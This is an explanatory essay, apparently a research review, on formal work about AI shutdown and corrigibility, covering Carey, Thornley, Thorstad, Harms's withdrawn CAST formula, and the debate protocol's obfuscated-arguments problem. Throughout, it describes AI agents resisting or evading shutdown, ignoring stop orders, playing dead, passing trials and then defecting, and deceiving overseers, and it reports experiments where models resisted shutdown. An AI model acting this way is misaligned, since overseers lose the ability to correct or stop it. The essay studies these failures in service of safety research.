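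The definitions of vigilance and caution also refer to the human's true utility function. A designer who could write that function down could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this. Their algorithm maximizes reward subject to their three conditions, and the proof that it works is immediate because those conditions define shutdown instructability. Nobody can yet compute the central term, just as nobody can yet compute the ideal goodness of a chess move. Their theorem about utility indifference also assumes much of what a sceptic would question. It guarantees a weak form of shutdown instructability only if, among other things, an indifferent agent always leaves the human vigilant.

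### A minus sign that became a plus

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent is unsure what people want and learns it from them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an agent has a reason to follow instructions, including instructions to shut down, when those instructions carry information about what the human values. The theorem assumes that the agent draws correct conclusions from its evidence.

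*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* uses a series of small games to show what happens if that assumption is false. In the first game, an unknown quantity θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can choose a safe option worth 1 to the human, or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. An agent with this error values the risky option at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it chooses the risky option whatever it believes about θ, and nothing the human says can change its choice.

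In 5% of cases, the error occurs and θ = 1. The human then loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the average is negative whatever instructions they give.

Carey then adds a point on the risky path where the human can order a shutdown. The faulty agent ignores the order because it expects to gain by continuing. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey, the human can ask for the safe option and then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path. This strategy earns 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But hard-coding fails if the agent can bypass the point where it would receive the order.

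| Design | What goes wrong | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| No hard-coding | The faulty agent ignores the order | Shut down on command |
| Hard-coded obedience, with a detour available | The faulty agent takes the detour | Do not prevent shutdown |
| Large reward for shutting down | Even an agent without the error shuts down, and does no work | Do not cause shutdown |
| Reward for shutting down equal to what the agent would expect on reaching the button | The faulty agent takes the detour if it gains even slightly by doing so | Do not prevent shutdown |

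Carey also counts the detours as failures of the requirement about successors. A detour could equally represent the agent removing the parts of itself that respond to the order.

Other researchers had suggested a safeguard against faulty models. The agent would obey the human for a trial period and act on its own judgment afterwards only if it had predicted the human's choices accurately. Carey describes an agent that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action every time afterwards. If the good action was shutting down, the agent would pass the test and then ignore every order to stop.

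Carey doesn't dispute the theorem but objects that it doesn't apply to many of the cases where other safeguards have failed, which is when people most need a shutdown button. An agent with a correct model of what people value would rarely need to be stopped. This is a strong objection to the theorem's premises, and it doesn't depend on sign errors being common, since Carey argues that a mistaken prior or a bad discount rate would cause similar problems.

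Soares and colleagues had already described the flaw fully in prose, with the agent that drugs people to satisfy them, before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published their theorem. The worked games still helped to specify a repair. Carey proposed a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors.

### Thorstad on the argument in words

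In a 2026 paper, Thorstad examined both a prose argument for shutdown resistance and a theorem about it, so we can compare the same critic's objections to each.

Soares and colleagues began from the prose argument that agents will probably resist shutdown because staying on serves almost any goal. Thorstad had to rewrite this argument before he could assess it. For an agent with many goals, the argument must show that staying on serves them all taken together, which requires an account of how the agent weighs conflicting goals. He also considered only shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe, and such a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. The rewritten argument works only if agents place no value on things like human welfare, or if their other goals can often outweigh a catastrophe. Thorstad calls these premises strong and finds no support for them in the original argument.

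The objection is reasonable, but it is partly aimed at Thorstad's own reconstruction of the argument. A defender could reply that the argument was never meant to rely on those premises, much as Turner could say that critics had misunderstood his concept. Someone who has published a theorem can't make that reply, because the theorem states its assumptions.

### Thornley's theorem and its six assumptions

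Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, considers an agent with three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Each option changes only the probability of a press, and not what happens after a press or without one. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
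2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, if everything else stays the same.
4. It doesn't mind when probability shifts between prospects that it considers equally good.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

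According to the theorem, an agent like this will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the future without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the future with one.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. By the third and fourth assumptions, trying to manipulate the button does not change how good each future is, so the three options differ only in how likely each future is. By the sixth assumption, an agent that would rather keep running prefers the 90% chance of doing so that it gets by trying to prevent a press to the 50% chance it gets by leaving the button alone.

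Thornley proved a second theorem because the first doesn't establish that the agent has any preference about the button. He imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. For instance, if it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and four in a long one, it must prefer five in a long run to three in a short one. This result also assumes Completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. A third theorem concerns patience. In Thornley's example, an agent willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 later will also give up 50 now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101.

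### The dog that drops it when asked

Thorstad disputes only the third of the six assumptions, indifference to attempted button manipulation, though he mentions that philosophers have challenged some of the others elsewhere. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but prefers dropping it if someone has asked him to. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down.

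He therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing might be disastrous, so the agent may prefer the future in which it is off. All six assumptions can still be true in that case, and the theorem then implies that the agent will help to shut itself down. The agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. If so, it will distinguish complying with a request from defying one, even if the consequences are otherwise identical, and the third assumption is false.

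Carey's faulty agent is a counterexample to the idea that a shutdown request will change the agent's beliefs in the right way. The request may lead the agent to update its beliefs about θ, but the agent prefers the harmful path under either belief. Thorstad's reply works only if the agent understands roughly what a catastrophe is and why people would mind.

The dog example also begins after the owner has spoken. Thorstad's own version of the problem requires that the agent not try to prevent requests, but a dog that obeys when asked may still learn to eat things where nobody can see him. If an agent acts before anyone has made a request, it is in Thornley's original situation, and the added step doesn't help. Thorstad could answer that a respectful agent would not avoid being asked either, but the example doesn't support that stronger claim.

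Thornley doesn't appear to have replied to Thorstad, but his paper had already considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button. He doubts that anyone could be confident the training had worked. An agent trained not to block the button might learn to avoid only the methods its developers tested. It could still mislead people about its behaviour, build a decoy button or ask another agent to interfere. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh a sufficiently attractive opportunity. Patient agents will give up a lot to control the button, so Thornley thinks they might do it even if they dislike it.

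Thorstad answers that developers would need to train in this particular dislike only if agents were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Agents that don't always do what people want may still be far from willing to do this. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but isn't going to eat him.

Experiments give each of them some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a set of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, all from 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow it, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, which fits Thorstad's point about requests. Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. That fell to 2% when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at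 Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. These results show that requests can change a model's behaviour, but they don't show how strong that effect would be when the model had much to lose, because nothing serious was at stake.

### Assumptions as a list of things to change

Thorstad and Thornley use the theorem differently. Thorstad asks whether it supports the claim that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down, so a doubtful assumption weakens the case for that claim. Thornley wants to build agents that leave the shutdown button alone. Such an agent must violate at least one of his theorem's conditions, so he treats violating one as a possible solution. For each condition, he asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether people could then still shut the agent down. He finds no condition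 for which both answers are clearly yes.

Other theorems about shutdown also depend heavily on a single condition. Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that would have performed perfectly during training. Thorstad objects that a system which has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This objection is more damaging than the dog example, because we already have a lot of evidence that current models apply what they have learned to new cases.

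A more reassuring theorem has a similar weak point. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) considers settings in which every nearly optimal agent shuts down within a certain expected time. It proves that in a sufficiently similar setting, nearly optimal agents will take at most one step longer, provided that they don't "play dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state, so anyone who relies on the theorem has to argue separately that the agent won't use one.

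Thornley has since worked on giving up Completeness. The aim is an agent that prefers some runs to others of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths, so that it has no reason to delay its shutdown. In 2026, Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, reported training agents in gridworlds to behave almost exactly this way. The agents chose at random between shorter and longer runs, and collected nearly as many coins as they could in either case.

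Thorstad objects that this training makes agents less useful. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects more coins, while an agent trained by the new method presses it only some of the time. The loss can be as large as the number of coins that are out of reach in the shorter run. But the training was designed to prevent agents from always extending their own runs for a few more coins. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often agents would resist shutdown without this training, and Thorstad and Thornley still disagree about that.

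## A flaw in a formula that readers missed, and one that a metaphor hid

Thorstad could pick out one assumption of Thornley's theorem because he had read the proof closely. Few people read the mathematics of another corrigibility proposal as closely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it in June 2024 with a formula that rewarded an AI system for ruining the world. He found the flaw himself and withdrew the formula 17 months later. He also warned that a metaphor in his prose had made the plan look easier than it was.

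### Measuring whether anyone is listening

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argued that developers should train an AI system to be corrigible and give it no other goal, an approach called "Corrigibility as Singular Target" (CAST). Soares and colleagues had listed separate requirements, but Harms thinks that obedience, openness, caution and willingness to shut down all follow from the single aim of keeping a particular person or group, called the principal, able to direct and correct the system.

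To state this aim mathematically, Harms needed a measure of the principal's power:

power = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d*′)]

Here *v* and *v*′ are value systems that each score every possible outcome. The formula draws both at random from a fixed distribution, and E is the average over those draws. In both halves, the principal holds the values *v*′, but *v* scores the outcome. Outcome *d* follows if the principal acts as someone with values *v* would, and *d*′ follows if the principal acts on *v*′. If the world responds to what the principal does, *d* should score better than *d*′. Harms subtracted the second half as a baseline so that a powerless person would score zero.

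The formula separates values from actions because of a problem Harms illustrated with a queen called Alice. She rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, so her meal is worth 44.5 to her on average. The baseline is 13.3, the average of the three dishes, because someone with random values is equally likely to order any of them. Alice's power is the difference, about 31. If the servants always brought what she ordered, it would be about 57. But if they ignored her orders, read her face and brought her favourite every time, her power would be zero, because her orders would have no effect on what she ate.

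The full measure of corrigibility starts with how much power the AI gives the principal compared with doing nothing. To discourage brainwashing, Harms multiplied this by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls if the AI changes the principal's values.

### Why ruin scores higher than obedience

Harms later examined a simpler case, in which people's actions reveal exactly which values they are acting on and the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. The formula then becomes

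power = E[*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*))] − E[*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))]

where *f* is the AI's rule for choosing an outcome. The rule takes two inputs, the values the principal holds and the values the principal's actions express. In the baseline, these are always the same.

Suppose there are two equally likely value systems, one favouring a world full of gardens and the other a world full of libraries. Under each, the favoured world is worth 1, the other is worth 0 and a ruined world is worth −10. An obedient AI provides whatever the principal's actions ask for. A destructive AI does the same when the principal's actions and values differ, but ruins the world when they match.

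| AI | *v* and *v*′ | Score of outcome | Baseline | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Same | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Obedient | Different | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive | Same | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Destructive | Different | 1 | −10 | 11 |

The two value systems are the same in half of the draws, so the obedient AI averages 0.5 and the destructive one 5.5. The destructive AI gains because it always ruins the world in the baseline, and subtracting −10 adds 10. When *v* and *v*′ are the same, ruining the world doesn't lower its score, because the −10 appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out.

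In real use, people mostly ask for what they want, so their actions match their values. The AI that scores best under the formula would therefore ruin the world almost every time and obey only in the imaginary cases that the formula uses for comparison. The factor against brainwashing doesn't prevent this, because in this model the AI can ruin the world without changing anyone's values.

Harms had considered whether an AI might gain by making the baseline bad. He reasoned that the AI has no information about *v* in the baseline, so it couldn't aim for an outcome that is bad by *v* in particular. But the AI can make the baseline bad without knowing *v*, because some outcomes are terrible by almost any values.

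### Repairs that keep the baseline and one that drops it

The simplest repair is to drop the baseline. The obedient AI then scores 1 and the destructive one −4.5, which reverses the ranking. An AI that reads minds and ignores actions scores only 0.5, so the repaired formula still gives a higher score to an AI that responds to actions.

Harms saw a new problem with this repair. If the principal's words are ambiguous, the AI does best by serving whatever values are most common or simplest. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so the AI might gather power until someone made the request clear. In the example, suppose the principal mumbles and the AI can't tell whether the request is for gardens or libraries. A guess scores 0.5 on average. If a stock of resources is worth 0.9 to either value system, gathering resources scores 0.9. The original formula gives no credit for gathering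 resources, because the stock is worth 0.9 in the baseline too and the two cancel. The baseline was useful because it removed the credit for benefits that people would get whatever they asked for.

Other repairs keep a baseline but weaken it. In a comment on *0. CAST*, one reader suggested subtracting only half of it and thought this would stop the AI from ruining the world. With two value systems, it does: the non-destructive AI outscores the destructive one by 0.75 to 0.5. But if a third, equally likely value system wants a world full of stadiums, the destructive AI again scores higher, by 2.33 to 0.83. Ruining the world lowers the AI's score only when two randomly drawn value systems match. This becomes less likely as the number of systems grows, while the gain from a ruined baseline stays the same.

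Harms considered a more elaborate baseline, in which the principal holds a third random value system *v*\* and acts on *v*′. The destructive AI is then no longer guaranteed a match in the baseline, and its score falls to 0.25, below the obedient AI's 0.5. But an AI can still beat the obedient AI's score with another strategy. Suppose it can plant the gardens in a way that the library-lover rates at −10, and build the libraries in a way that the garden-lover rates at −10. If it grants every request this way, the outcome scores 1 and the baseline averages −4.5, so the AI's power score is 5.5.

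Harms had noticed this possibility in 2024. Late in his original derivation, he wrote that an AI could raise its score by making each value system's ideal world as bad as possible for the others. He wasn't sure how much to worry about the subtracted term and said it needed more thought.

By the repair test, the incentive to do harm comes from the baseline, since it returns in versions that reward the AI for making the baseline worse and disappears when the baseline is removed. It doesn't come from the prose idea of keeping people in charge, since nobody would say the principal is in control of a ruined world. But the repairs also suggest a difficulty in measuring power as a difference. The AI gets credit for benefits unrelated to the principal's choices if the formula has no comparison, and may gain by making the alternative worse if it has one. A few failed attempts don't show that every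 formula must have one of these problems. Harms chose not to repair his formula and kept it only as a cautionary tale.

### What readers checked

The formula was public, and anyone could have found the flaw with a few lines of algebra. Harms wrote that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to notice the flaw. Not many people had scrutinised the mathematics, he wrote, and as far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had vetted it seriously.

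Readers' votes fit this account. On the forum where Harms published the series, the overview had 164 points, a post of stories about corrigible behaviour had 76, and the post with the formula had 26, the lowest score in the series. The next post, a long review of other people's work, had 64, so readers hadn't simply given up partway. The post in which Harms withdrew the formula had 109.

The readers who commented on the formula mostly discussed the factor against brainwashing. One pointed out that an AI trying to keep people's values as they would have been without it couldn't protect them from manipulation by anyone else. Harms agreed and added that such an AI might even manipulate its principal on behalf of the outsiders who would otherwise have done so. These are the kind of counterexamples that Armstrong derived from AUP, so a formula could still produce them here. But readers were examining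 a factor that Harms had already called the most obvious weakness of his measure. Others asked whether corrigibility simply means doing what the principal wants, which they could discuss without the mathematics.

One reader did test the power formula, asking why the AI wouldn't push Alice into always ordering pizza if pizza is the easiest dish to provide. Harms replied that if Alice orders pizza whatever her values are, the two halves of the formula are equal and her power is zero. The reader accepted that the single-step version looked fine and moved on to a case with several steps. But the flaw was in the single-step version. Because of the same cancellation that reassured the reader, the formula doesn't penalize ruin when *v* and *v*′ are the same.

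Harms found the flaw in November 2025 while working through a toy problem at another researcher's request. He concluded that he shouldn't trust his own mathematics, and that people should be very wary of a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values. Carey had warned about a programmer mistyping a minus sign as a plus, but Harms had put his minus sign there on purpose.

By then the formula had begun to influence plans for training. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) presented CAST in prose five months before the withdrawal. It listed several ways to train a corrigible model, including rewarding it according to a formal measure of corrigibility, for which it cited Harms's earlier work. The main text contains no formula for readers to check. In 2024 Harms had called it a grave mistake to put formal measures of corrigibility at the centre of training,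 and had preferred to have models imitate well-chosen examples.

Several things may explain why so few people checked. Harms had labelled the formula "faux" and said it was certainly wrong, which gave critics little reason to refute it. One reader found the notation harder to follow than that of the 2015 paper. Another, who thought most people underestimated the series, said he hadn't paid much attention to the formalism and didn't see why it would matter for current methods of building AI. The case shows that an exact formula won't draw exploits unless someone looks for them, but one case can't show whether equations put readers off in general, which experiments in other fields have tested. After the withdrawal, a commenter suggested that authors publish broken formulas as exercises for readers to find the flaws in, because people rarely get to practise this.

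### A basin that catches near misses

The hope that developers could reach corrigibility gradually rested on a metaphor from a 2017 essay by Christiano, which described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. An ordinary agent builds successors that share its own preferences, so it passes on any mistakes in them. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the next version to know them more accurately. Designers would therefore only have to get close to corrigibility. Christiano contrasted walking along the bottom of a ravine with walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall.

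Harms relied on the same picture. He argued that an almost corrigible AI should help its developers make it more corrigible, or at least not resist them. If it began to plot against them, for example, another part of it might notice, leave them a note and shut the AI down. But he also thought the usual reasons for an AI to protect itself and gain resources might make it less corrigible over time, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

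Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, persuaded him that the picture was misleading. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (Shapira, 2025), a recorded conversation with Harms, Gillen called corrigibility a really good target and objected only to reaching it by finding and patching faults.

### Closeness in behaviour and closeness in design

The metaphor conflates two kinds of distance. An AI can be close to perfect corrigibility in its behaviour, meaning that it almost always accepts correction. It can also be close in its design, meaning that a small change to its program or parameters would make it perfectly corrigible. An AI that is close in one way may not be close in the other.

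Carey's sign error shows how a tiny change in design can have a large effect on behaviour. Harms gives an example of the reverse, where a small improvement in behaviour requires a large change in design. Suppose that neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. To reach it, developers with a very good network would have to abandon neural networks and build an almost entirely new kind of mind, even though they would seem to be near the bottom of the basin. Nothing about the old network would ensure that the new mind started inside the basin.

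Christiano had partly anticipated this. He wrote in the same essay that some small changes in the space of possible minds would surely tip an agent off the balance beam. Designers would have to represent their agents so that the likely changes stay within the ravine, which he thought they could do with agents that follow an overseer's short-term preferences. Designers therefore have to engineer the basin and can't assume that corrigibility always comes with one. This qualification is only a few sentences near the middle of the essay, and it is much harder to remember than the ravine.

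### When testing runs out of visible faults

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that even if the basin exists, it would help less than it seems to, because people have to notice a fault before they can fix it. He compares AI developers to engineers who must build a cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They quickly find and fix leaks and drag, and the ship soon passes every test. But their customer needs it to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The engineers can't learn how strong the bolts must be from more lake tests, so they need a theory of waves, salt and rust.

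For an AI system, the severe test comes after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Gillen describes a system that behaves well because it consults an imagined overseer whenever it believes the overseer knows more than it does. The system passes every early test, but once it has learned more than any overseer, it stops consulting, though nobody has changed its rules. Like Thornley, Gillen worries that a system trained against examples of bad behaviour may learn only to pass the tests, which would make such faults harder to find.

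Some readers defended the gradual approach, and one asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI has begun to change but still wants to help and reports the change. Gillen replied that this is possible but that most of his examples are more abrupt, because someone who stops endorsing a habit usually does so as soon as they think about it. The reader answered that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that those who lose their religion tend to do so in stages, with doubts a pastor could notice. Gillen accepted that as a decent analogy. The exchange weakens his argument where change is slow and visible, but a highly capable system might change quickly or hide its doubts.

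Gillen also agrees that every fault developers fix improves the odds a little. But he expects the benefit to level off once the visible faults are gone, and he thinks failure would still be almost certain at that point. He reached that estimate by imagining many faults that tests would miss and judging how likely each one is. He admits this method could exaggerate the risk, so his case for a limit to testing is stronger than his case for near-certain failure.

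### Trying to repair the metaphor

Someone can apply the repair test to a metaphor by restating it without the flaw. One restatement is that developers will stay in the basin if they change the AI in small enough steps. A critic objected that a mind can change in a huge number of directions and a basin has to be stable in all of them. If each of a million directions independently had a 99.999% chance of being stable, the chance that all were stable would be about 1 in 22,000. A defender replied that the directions aren't independent and that training changes a model in relatively few of them. This makes the basin more plausible but doesn't prove it exists. Harms regards progress by small steps as a significant extra assumption, and the process he had proposed includes larger, deliberate redesigns.

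In another version, people do the pulling. One commenter compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can switch it to an awkward programming language and back again, but if they upload software that doesn't work, the probe ignores every later signal. This version doesn't depend on a claim about distances between minds, but it works only if the engineers recognise a bad upload before they send it, which brings back Gillen's objection about faults that tests don't reveal.

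The confusion between the two kinds of distance was a flaw in the wording, because careful restatements avoid it. The difficulty of knowing whether an AI is still in the basin is more than a flaw in the wording, since it remains in both restatements. Critics didn't need a formula to find either problem, but they made progress by asking what "close" measured, much as a mathematician would ask for a definition of distance. Nobody in the discussion defended the original power formula after Harms published his algebra, whereas people still disagree about how much of the basin idea holds up. One reader of *0. CAST* concluded that a better metaphor would show a weaker and less reliable advantage that still matters.

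Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target for anyone who insists on building very powerful AI, because developers might recover from a near miss. He now believes they could recover only with a good theory of how an AI's mind will change once it is in use, and that nobody has one yet.

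## A flaw found by people playing the game and then made exact: debate

Harms found the flaw in his formula by doing algebra, whereas people found the most serious known flaw in debate by arguing about physics problems in front of a judge. Theorists have since worked out which questions this flaw affects and how far new rules can help.

### The claim in words and the theorem

The 2018 case for debate rests on a claim in ordinary English: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The honest debater only has to keep pointing to the flaw in the lie until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. Irving and colleagues said only evidence could show whether the claim holds in a given setting. In their first test, two AI debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to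 88.9%.

To prove a theorem, they replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that answers yes or no. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question *q* is yes, and Bob disputes it. If each of them speaks once, Alice can win when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which means that she can make some statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever reply *y* Bob gives. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula. If longer questions get proportionately longer debates, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE.

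Suppose, for example, that Alice says there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. If she gives the correct figure, 95, she is claiming 74 primes in the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split her count for it in the same way. After about ten divisions, she is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge can check whether that number is prime.

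### What unlimited computing power hid

Bob wins that debate because he knows which half contains the false count. The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always count the primes himself. A real opponent couldn't count the primes up to 2²⁰⁰, because the best exact method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far beyond any computer. Such an opponent might have good reason to doubt Alice's total and still not know which half to challenge.

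The informal claim compares how hard it is to lie with how hard it is to refute a lie. In the theorem neither is hard, so the theorem is no evidence of which is harder. As with the theorems about shutdown, critics could accept the proof and dispute a premise.

The assumption was easy to see. Irving and colleagues said their complexity results were only analogies, and Irving and others soon pointed out that the best moves might be too hard for real debaters to compute. But nobody knew whether this problem would arise in ordinary debates or only in specially constructed cases.

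### Physics debates between people

In 2019, dialogue systems were still too weak to debate in ordinary language, so a team at OpenAI used people instead. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two experts stood in for powerful AI systems and a less expert judge for the human overseer. One expert honestly defended the right answer, and the other tried to win with a wrong one.

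The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but confuse beginners. One problem asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) Judges had up to ten minutes, and the team wanted them to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time. The target was this high because honesty was supposed to have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a statistically detectable one.

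At first the debaters exchanged short messages. These debates didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether it would matter if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and then changed the subject with another question.

The team repeatedly ran debates, looked for a failure, described it as precisely as they could and changed the rules to prevent it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes these changes, including the following.

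| What the dishonest debater could do | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Debaters list separate claims and objections, and the next round covers just one of them |
| Make true claims that together mislead the judge | Debaters can devote a round to which answer those claims support |
| Make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, made when the debater gave the statement |
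| Keep returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of the score |
| Claim 99.99% certainty where 98% is right, and win 98% of the time | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |

The third rule depends on developers being able to copy an AI system. The copy isn't shown the later part of the debate, so a liar must settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction. Human players approximated the copy with a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

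These tricks are all exploits, and none depends on a formula. The original rules were loosely worded, but they determined who won, and players were trying hard to win. Turner's "don't gain power" never faced a similar test because nobody had to play by it. Repairs based on the players' experience also gradually made the debate rules precise.

### A lie in a thousand pieces

One problem remained after all the new rules. Suppose *N* is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that *N* is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice falsely claims that *N* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *N* into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of *N*. All but one of these 1,000 claims are true.

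Bob has run the quick test, so he knows one claim is false. To identify it, he would need to know roughly where the smaller factor lies, and nobody has published a practical way to find that for numbers of this size. If he challenges a range at random, his chance of catching the lie is one in a thousand. If the ranges are still too large for the judge to check, Alice can divide the challenged range into 1,000 smaller ones, and Bob's chance falls to one in a million.

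Bob could tell the judge that one of the claims must be wrong even though he doesn't know which. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument with 1,000 steps. Checking a step would rarely help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step of the sound argument is correct and so is almost every step of the false one. Barnes and Christiano call this the **obfuscated arguments problem**, and they had no fix for it.

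They doubted that factoring itself would fool anyone, because the honest side's argument is a proof that the quick test works, and a judge could probably see that checking such a proof is much easier than factoring *N*. Their evidence came from the physics debates, where they could build a misleading argument of this kind for every question they were studying. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.

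The recipe also works in formal logic. To defend a false statement *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false. She claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but she doesn't know which. She can split each in the same way, and after ten rounds one of her 1,024 claims is false.

Honest arguments were also long and fragile, so they were hard to tell apart from these. In two partly written examples, less than half of the argument already contained about 30 claims, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim to favour the honest side. One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of the misleading kind. Barnes answered that experts are often suspicious because of a feeling that comes from solving many similar problems, and that debate is poor at checking such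 knowledge. She also said the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors.

The discovery greatly narrowed the range of questions that debate could handle in theory. Questioning copies of debaters with unlimited computing power had extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters of realistic power, judges could trust only answers to questions in MA, where a debater can write out the whole argument and a judge can check it using some random choices.

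### Writing the whole argument out

If Alice must write out every step in a form that people can judge, she can't hide an error among claims that nobody can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned this idea into a theorem about debaters with limited computing power. Alice writes out the full working, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the working has *T* steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than *T* steps of computation, even against a liar with far more computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however large *T* becomes.

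*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later explanation by the same researchers, gives the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Under the plan, an AI system leaves out any study with clearly flawed methods, which requires a human judgment for each study. Alice predicts all of these judgments, Bob disputes one prediction, and a person settles the dispute.

The drawback is the length of the written argument. A model may solve a problem quickly with shortcuts it learned in training, while a version that people could check might be as long as the training data. Suppose Alice's solution has 1,000 steps and each one expands into 1,000 simpler steps, so the full version has a million. Alice could write only about 2,000 steps in total if Bob picked one original step for her to expand, but Bob would need to know which step is wrong. If he can't tell, he has to ask for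 all of them, and the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

The same researchers considered letting Bob test Alice on similar problems whose answers he had secretly prepared. If she couldn't solve those, the judge would have reason to doubt that she knew the answers to her own. They found examples where this worked and others where it didn't.

Some researchers later set the problem aside to study other aspects of debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a debate the judge has to read. They proved that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They again assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

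### Making the liar find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer asked Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too low or too high. In the last round, apart from a scaling factor, she receives

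truth − Bob's probability, if she said "too low"

Bob's probability − truth, if she said "too high"

where truth is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever she gains.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. If Alice picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. Her average gain is zero, and saying "too high" does no better. Alice knows no more than Bob about which range contains the factor, so she can't exploit his ignorance.

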